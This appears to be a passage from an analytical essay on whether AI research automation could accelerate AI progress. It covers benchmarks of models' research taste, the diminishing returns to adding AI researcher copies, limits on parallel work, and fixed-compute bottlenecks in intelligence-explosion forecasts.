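The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

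The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results after the full 40 hours, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Newer models have improved mainly in how fast they reach a given result.

The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature for each of 540 final submissions and judge its originality. Most submissions tuned or combined known methods and some changed a known method, but none contained a new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either, so the test gives little information about whether models or experts would be better at inventing.

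Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

All these figures come from tasks with a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that someone would evaluate their work. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but such a drop would be unsurprising, since the models had to guess what counted as progress. The experts did not attempt this version and might also have done worse.

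### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. This comes closer to testing whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which TasteVal does not test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

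Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers were highly confident in their judgement and the two proposals differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most other models were within the range that guessing could produce.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

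Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 percent. If these pairs belong to the 92, as seems likely, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Comparing proposals across questions matters more for dividing copies among problems, so 60 percent may understate how useful Fable 5 could be for that task.

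A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each one, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. A laboratory about to spend millions of dollars on a project would think for longer. In TasteVal, Opus 5 did better when it reasoned more between experiments, although that doesn't show that more reasoning would help it judge proposals.

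### How both results can be true

Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with the usual scoring, but it was near chance on TASTE.

The most likely reason is that models get feedback in TasteVal. A model that picks a poor experiment there sees a disappointing result within hours and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a whole project before anyone has started it. Performance fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring, which is consistent with this explanation.

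TasteVal scores models against the results of experiments that were run, while TASTE scores them on agreement with human researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the projects in TASTE's 92 pairs, so the models could be right in some of the cases where they disagree with the researchers. This is less plausible because the models' own unusual ideas don't tend to be good.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models using only research published up to 2025, with papers that appeared in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the models' proposals less likely to succeed, and rated those that matched no human paper worst. Published papers have an advantage here, because researchers usually drop ideas that fail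 before publishing. Still, the ratings suggest that most of the models' unusual ideas are poor ones rather than good ones people had overlooked, so a laboratory that forces copies of a model to be original should expect many failures.

Anthropic suggests that a large number of attempts might make up for poor taste. This is plausible where each attempt needs few resources and a reliable score identifies the good ones. In the spring experiment, each training run took less than two hours. A laboratory choosing between projects that each need months of work on thousands of chips can't try them all, and has to rely on the kind of judgement that TASTE tests.

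### A forecast from experimental taste

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated what their trend would imply for AI progress and expressed it in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point increase.

They put this rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting simulation, in place of its assumption of about 8 points per doubling. The simulation can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes AI progress faster and faster. The new rate raised the share of runs where this happened from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

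For a second calculation, they used an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 0.154 in natural logarithms, or about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated an effect of only about 0.09, without counting better taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend raises the value of experimental computing by:

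ln(2) / 4.6 = 0.151 per point

If AI runs the whole laboratory, adding this effect makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, this result holds only in the upper half of that range, and it doesn't hold at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

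Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. Both calculations assume that a trend measured on single-chip tasks also applies to frontier research, where experiments are far larger. The simulation also assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. The TASTE results do not support this assumption, and if it is wrong, the trend in experimental taste alone will overstate how fast research taste as a whole is improving.

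TasteVal also tests one researcher running one experiment at a time, so its compute multiplier doesn't measure how much each additional copy of that researcher would add.

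## What falling returns to headcount mean for the speed of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress account for project dilution mainly through λ, the percentage rise in the rate of progress when the number of researchers rises by one percent. If a company replaces its researchers with a thousand times as many equally able copies, and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1,000^λ times as fast. The speedup is 178 times if λ is 0.75, but only 16 times if λ is 0.4.

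| λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Time to make a decade's progress | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 days | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 178 | 3 weeks | 22 times |
| 0.4 | 16 | 8 months | 316 times |
| 0.14 | 2.6 | 4 years | 14 million times |

Here, a decade's progress means what the original workforce would have achieved in ten years. The last copy adds about 13 percent of what an average researcher contributed before the expansion if λ is 0.75, and about 0.6 percent if λ is 0.4.

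A thousandfold expansion of the research workforce is a realistic case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to replace researchers may need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until methods that need less compute arrived.

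### When progress accelerates

When AI copies do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β) in Ord's version of the idea production function. Progress keeps accelerating, rather than speeding up once, only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, the second case gives infinite progress after eight months, so physical limits must eventually slow it. Davidson and Eth call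 such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion when it comes from better software alone.

Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r > 1. How sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. For a given r, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 3, that is 63 percent as long when λ is 1 and 83 percent as long when λ is 0.4. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and a low λ makes the slowdown gentler. So someone who accepts an estimate of r and then learns that λ is low should expect a smaller initial jump and a steadier rate of progress afterwards, but has no new reason to doubt that progress will accelerate.

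### Where the values of λ come from

None of the values in the first table comes from counting copies of an AI researcher. The 0.75 is a round figure that forecasters assume.

The 0.4 estimate comes from data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change in practice games. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research effort by the number of tests, and progress by how much extra computing time would have given the same gain in playing strength. A λ estimated from these data describes the return to more tests, so it can't be read as the return to more people. That λ would be low if the extra tests mostly went to weaker proposals, whether because less able developers had joined or because the good ideas were already taken.

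The lowest value, 0.14, applies to research spending. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, makes software progress depend on that spending raised to the power λ. A thousand times the spending may not buy a thousand times the research, because a spending boom raises salaries and chip prices. Copies also become cheaper as software improves, so the same budget buys more of them each year. For both reasons, forecasters shouldn't apply 0.14 to a number of copies. *GATE* lets users lower λ if they want more cautious results.

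Forethought's interviewees guessed that 900 times as much thinking would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The table below adds the earlier estimate from the NIH stimulus grants and the λ implied by that guess.

| Source | What increases | λ | What else may lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH stimulus grants | Grants | 0.7 to 0.9 | Smaller teams |
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.4 | Less able developers |
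| Forethought's interviewees | Thinking, with the same chips | 0.10 to 0.44 | Waiting for experiments |
| *GATE* | Money | 0.14 | Rising prices |

Ranking alone is unlikely to explain the lower values of λ. On the Pareto lists considered earlier, the best 1 percent of problems would have to hold 16 percent of the total value to give a λ of 0.4, and more than half to give a λ of 0.14.

Better data on a field's growth might not be enough to separate λ from β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If both grow at 10 percent a year, r is 1, but λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.4. Separating them requires sudden changes in effort, followed by a measurable response.

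Researchers must also choose what to count as effort. For chess programs, they could count only people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts smaller. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect. Bad measurements are a more plausible explanation than useless research. They also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs across many studies, which at least makes a λ of 1 unlikely for human research.

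### Removing talent dilution

If the researchers added over time were less able, an estimate of λ from human headcounts is too low for AI copies. Ekerdt and Wu's work gives an idea of the size of the error. They found that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent over a period in which the number of American researchers rose about sixfold, so the amount of effective research rose only about threefold.

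Suppose the true λ, with ability held constant, was 0.75. Other things equal, progress would then have become 2.3 times as fast, and an economist estimating λ from headcount alone would have found 0.47. Six times as many copies of one researcher would have made progress 3.8 times as fast. This correction applies only where the input is a number of people, so it does not apply to the Stockfish or *GATE* figures.

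In the latest summary of their paper, which extends the data to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu attribute half of the decline in research productivity to falling ability among researchers. Productivity growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose sixfold, so progress per researcher fell to about a sixth of its 1960 level, or about a third after adjusting for ability. Equally able AI copies would still face this threefold decline if they had to make the same discoveries under the same conditions.

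Evidence beyond earnings also points to a decline in ability. In Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix, American scientists and engineers have lower and more spread-out test scores in a later cohort than in an earlier one, while other workers show no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of each patent. The patent evidence is less convincing, because recent inventors have had less time to gain experience and may need to learn more before they can contribute.

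The threefold decline may still combine the effects of a λ below 1, which lowers output per researcher as more people work at the same time, and a β above 0, which lowers it as they use up easier ideas. Ekerdt and Wu don't separate the two because both have the same effect on long-run growth in their kind of model. They do distinguish both from talent dilution, which depends on the share of the population doing research. If the population and the number of researchers doubled together, average ability need not fall, but the researchers could still get in one another's way.

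In their main example, with productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year and λ set to 1, the adjustment lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93. That raises r from about 0.6 to just over 1, which changes the forecast from deceleration to acceleration. But the result depends heavily on which measure of economic growth is used. Epoch AI cites an r of 0.32 for the American economy from Bloom and colleagues, and got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce that figure. Even with the full adjustment, those figures would rise to only about 0.5 to 0.6.

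Copying could also lower λ, because copies tend to have the same ideas. In the earlier example, where uncoordinated copies pick from 200 ideas, the elasticity of the number of different ideas with respect to the number of copies falls from 0.95 at 20 copies to 0.58 at 200 and 0.03 at 1,000. Human recruits would do better only if they drew on a wider range of ideas, which they probably would.

Copies would therefore lose their advantage over human recruits in a sixfold expansion like the American one if λ were 0.47 for copies and 0.75 for equally able people. Nobody has measured λ for copies well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.47. A laboratory can probably raise it by assigning copies to different problems, although Anthropic's two experiments gave conflicting results on how much starting directions help.

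### A ceiling on parallel work

All these calculations use a constant λ. Trammell argues that λ can't be constant for very large workforces, because then enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell's example is a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

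Suppose 100 engineers could double the factory's productivity in a year. Even with a λ of 0.4, the formula implies that about 63 trillion engineers could do it in ten minutes. A low λ greatly increases the number of engineers needed for rapid progress, but never makes it impossible. *GATE* has the same problem, because it limits how efficient software can become but not how quickly enough spending could bring software close to that limit.

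Trammell instead adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example. This technology limits how many researchers can work usefully at any moment, and any beyond that limit add nothing.

Better tools can raise the ceiling, and whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly they raise it. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecast stands. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates more gently. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep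 raising it.

A simple version of the formula shows how the cases differ. Suppose the ceiling is proportional to A^p, so that p measures how strongly better software raises it. When the ceiling is what limits research, growth is proportional to A^(pλ−β). With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, the results are:

| p | What happens | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | The ceiling makes no difference | 84% |
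| 0.8 | Slower acceleration | 93% |
| 0.67 | Steady exponential growth | 100% |
| 0.5 | Growth slows down | 109% |

Part of the ceiling exists because some steps must happen in sequence. Most calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Nor can a company avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible models would require a structure too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

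The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination. Trammell expects machine researchers to bring a one-time improvement in coordination, which would raise the ceiling, but a company whose workforce keeps growing would eventually reach the higher ceiling too. Raising it again is a research problem, and the number of researchers who can work on that problem is also limited.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept pace with the number of researchers, which would explain why the limit is hard to find in historical data. This makes the argument difficult to test on human research and weakens any forecast that applies a λ measured over a few decades of gradual hiring to a thousandfold increase in researchers within months.

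Trammell proposes an experiment that could find the ceiling more directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could then see where extra agents start mostly repeating work or getting in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools move that point. The accompanying paper also suggests studying past records in the NanoGPT contest to see which improvements depend on earlier ones. Those probably had to come in sequence, while independent improvements could have been found at the same time.

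The comparisons by Schmidgall and Moor and by Tan and colleagues used at most four agents or laboratories at once, far too few to find a ceiling that might lie in the thousands. The result of a larger experiment would also depend on how chips were allocated. If groups of every size had the same total number of chips, the result would reflect a shortage of chips as well as of separate tasks. Giving each agent its own chips would bring the result closer to pure project dilution but make the experiment much more expensive.

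### Better researchers instead of more of them

λ is much less of a worry if AI researchers improve in ability as well as in number. One more able researcher may see a good experiment that a thousand weaker ones would miss, and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn's forecast, in which better research taste is enough to make progress accelerate, relies on this kind of improvement.

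Faster thinking also avoids the falling returns to headcount. Suppose a company can have 900 times as much thinking, either as 900 copies of each researcher or as 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.4, the 900 copies make progress 15 times as fast. Having 30 copies makes it 3.9 times as fast, and if their extra speed counts in full, it multiplies that by 30, to 117 times. A company should therefore prefer faster copies to more copies when thinking is the main constraint. The Forethought interviewees guessed far lower for this combination of 30 copies and 30 times the speed, because most of them expected experiments to hold progress back.

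Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Some growth models suggest this would help progress a great deal, because discoveries and know-how would stay in one place.

These replies weaken the link between a low λ and slow progress, but they don't raise λ. They also make historical data a poorer guide, since no previous workforce has become both larger and rapidly more able in this way.

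### Have returns been high enough?

Davidson and Eth take the more direct approach of asking whether software has improved faster than the research effort behind it, which would put r above 1. They don't estimate λ. Their main evidence is Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of software. The last two columns of the table show what each estimate would imply if copies did all the research on a fixed number of chips and nothing else changed.

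| Type of software | r | Length of each doubling if λ is 1 | Length of each doubling if λ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | 119% | 107% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% | 97% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 82% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% | 90% |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 61% | 82% |

Four of the five values are above 1, but the range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The value for Stockfish is more exactly 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it could also be above 1. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because there is detailed data for it over time, whereas each of the other estimates rests on a single average growth rate. Forethought gives computer vision more weight because it is closer to modern AI. Both choices are reasonable, but with a precise estimate for chess and only a vague one for vision, the value for AI research remains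 very uncertain.

The measures don't quite match the theory either. The feedback loop depends on how many copies a given number of chips can run, but the vision estimate is based on how much computing it takes to train a model. The estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is based on how much experience the program needs. For four of the fields, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of authors publishing relevant work. If the average author became less able as the field grew, r for equally able copies would be higher than these estimates, as in Ekerdt and Wu's example.

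Davidson and Eth adjust r upward for two reasons. Better prompting, faster ways to run a model and similar methods multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures don't capture might raise it by a similar factor. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements about quantities that nobody has measured well, and the case for acceleration is much weaker without them.

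Their graph of possible accelerations leaves out the "stepping on toes" effect. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the time per doubling would approach zero at 2.7 months with a λ of 1 (no such effect), and at 5.9 months with a λ of 0.4. A smaller initial speed-up would also lengthen the first doubling.

Trammell accepts part of this approach. In his model too, the feedback loop would be too weak for an explosion on fixed inputs if the quality of algorithms had grown more slowly than research effort. But finding that it grew faster doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the ceiling on parallel work may rise too slowly. It is therefore easier to use past values of r to argue against an explosion than for one.

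### A fixed number of chips

Even a laboratory with unlimited good ideas can test only as many as its chips allow. If it has 10,000 chips and a useful experiment needs 100 of them for a day, it can run 100 experiments a day. Shared equally among 1,000 copies of an AI researcher, that is one experiment per copy every ten days, and among a million copies it is one about every 27 years. Extra copies can still help by choosing and designing the experiments better, but they can't increase the number that run.

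To include this in the idea production function, let research effort depend on both the number of copies S and the number of experiments E:

research effort = S^(1−s) · E^s

Here s is the weight of experiments, and research effort replaces S in the original function. If E is fixed, the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of copies falls from λ to λ(1 − s). If s is two-thirds and λ is 0.75, the elasticity falls to 0.25, and a thousand times as many copies make progress only 5.6 times as fast. Because copies have a weight of only one-third, acceleration now requires an r above 3 instead of 1, and four of the five estimates in the table are below 3.

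The calculation changes if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If E rises in proportion to A, research effort does too, and the original condition of r > 1 applies again. Forethought gives the example of a model the size of GPT-3 that researchers can eventually train on a laptop instead of in a data centre.

But experiments that need less computing power help only if they remain informative. If companies use every gain in efficiency to build larger models, and a new method must work on the largest ones, the number of relevant tests may not rise. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted both possibilities to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured experiments by total computing power, they found that researchers and computing power could readily replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they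 found that each was of little use without the other. The first result allows for an intelligence explosion without more chips, while the second nearly rules one out.

Davidson and Eth suggest several ways around the limit. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Plentiful AI labour could also remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse the data more thoroughly afterwards. Research could shift towards prompts and the software around a model, which need few chips to test. All of these would make experiments more valuable, but each has diminishing returns. For example, once one copy of an AI has removed a bug, assigning more copies to that bug adds nothing.

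Fixed chips could also make good ideas run out sooner. In the past, growing computing power let researchers try methods that work only in larger models, so each increase in scale may have brought new easy ideas within reach. To account for these limits, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, so it is unsure whether progress would accelerate. Epoch AI is also cautious, because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and faster chips may have made much of the software progress possible.

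Training time also limits the speed of progress. Training a leading model has often taken months, during which the company has to keep using the old one. Companies could shorten this wait as methods improve. If a two-month training run became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut it to about three weeks and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power.
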